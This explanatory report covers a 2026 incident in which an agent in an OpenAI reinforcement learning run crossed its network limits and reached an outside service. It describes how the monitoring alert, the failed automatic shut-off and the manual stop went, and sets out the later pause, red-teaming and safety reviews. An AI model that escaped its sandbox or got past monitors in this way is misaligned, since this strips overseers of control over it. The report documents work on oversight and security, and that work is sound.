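On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI reinforcement learning run crossed its network limits and reached an outside service. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But the run continued for more than two hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off failed to trigger and staff eventually stopped the run by hand. Most of the delay came after detection, and a better detector wouldn't have shortened that part.

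OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and a later review found earlier cases that monitoring had rated as less severe than expected, partly because some alerts had been read as failed attempts.

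OpenAI would not restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The penalty evidently hadn't been enough to prevent it. OpenAI planned to use a new run with additional alignment measures and tests.

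Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that its red-teaming had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet without monitors detecting it. The red-teaming had found other weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences, and large-scale red-teaming became part of the company's safety cases. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that about three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.
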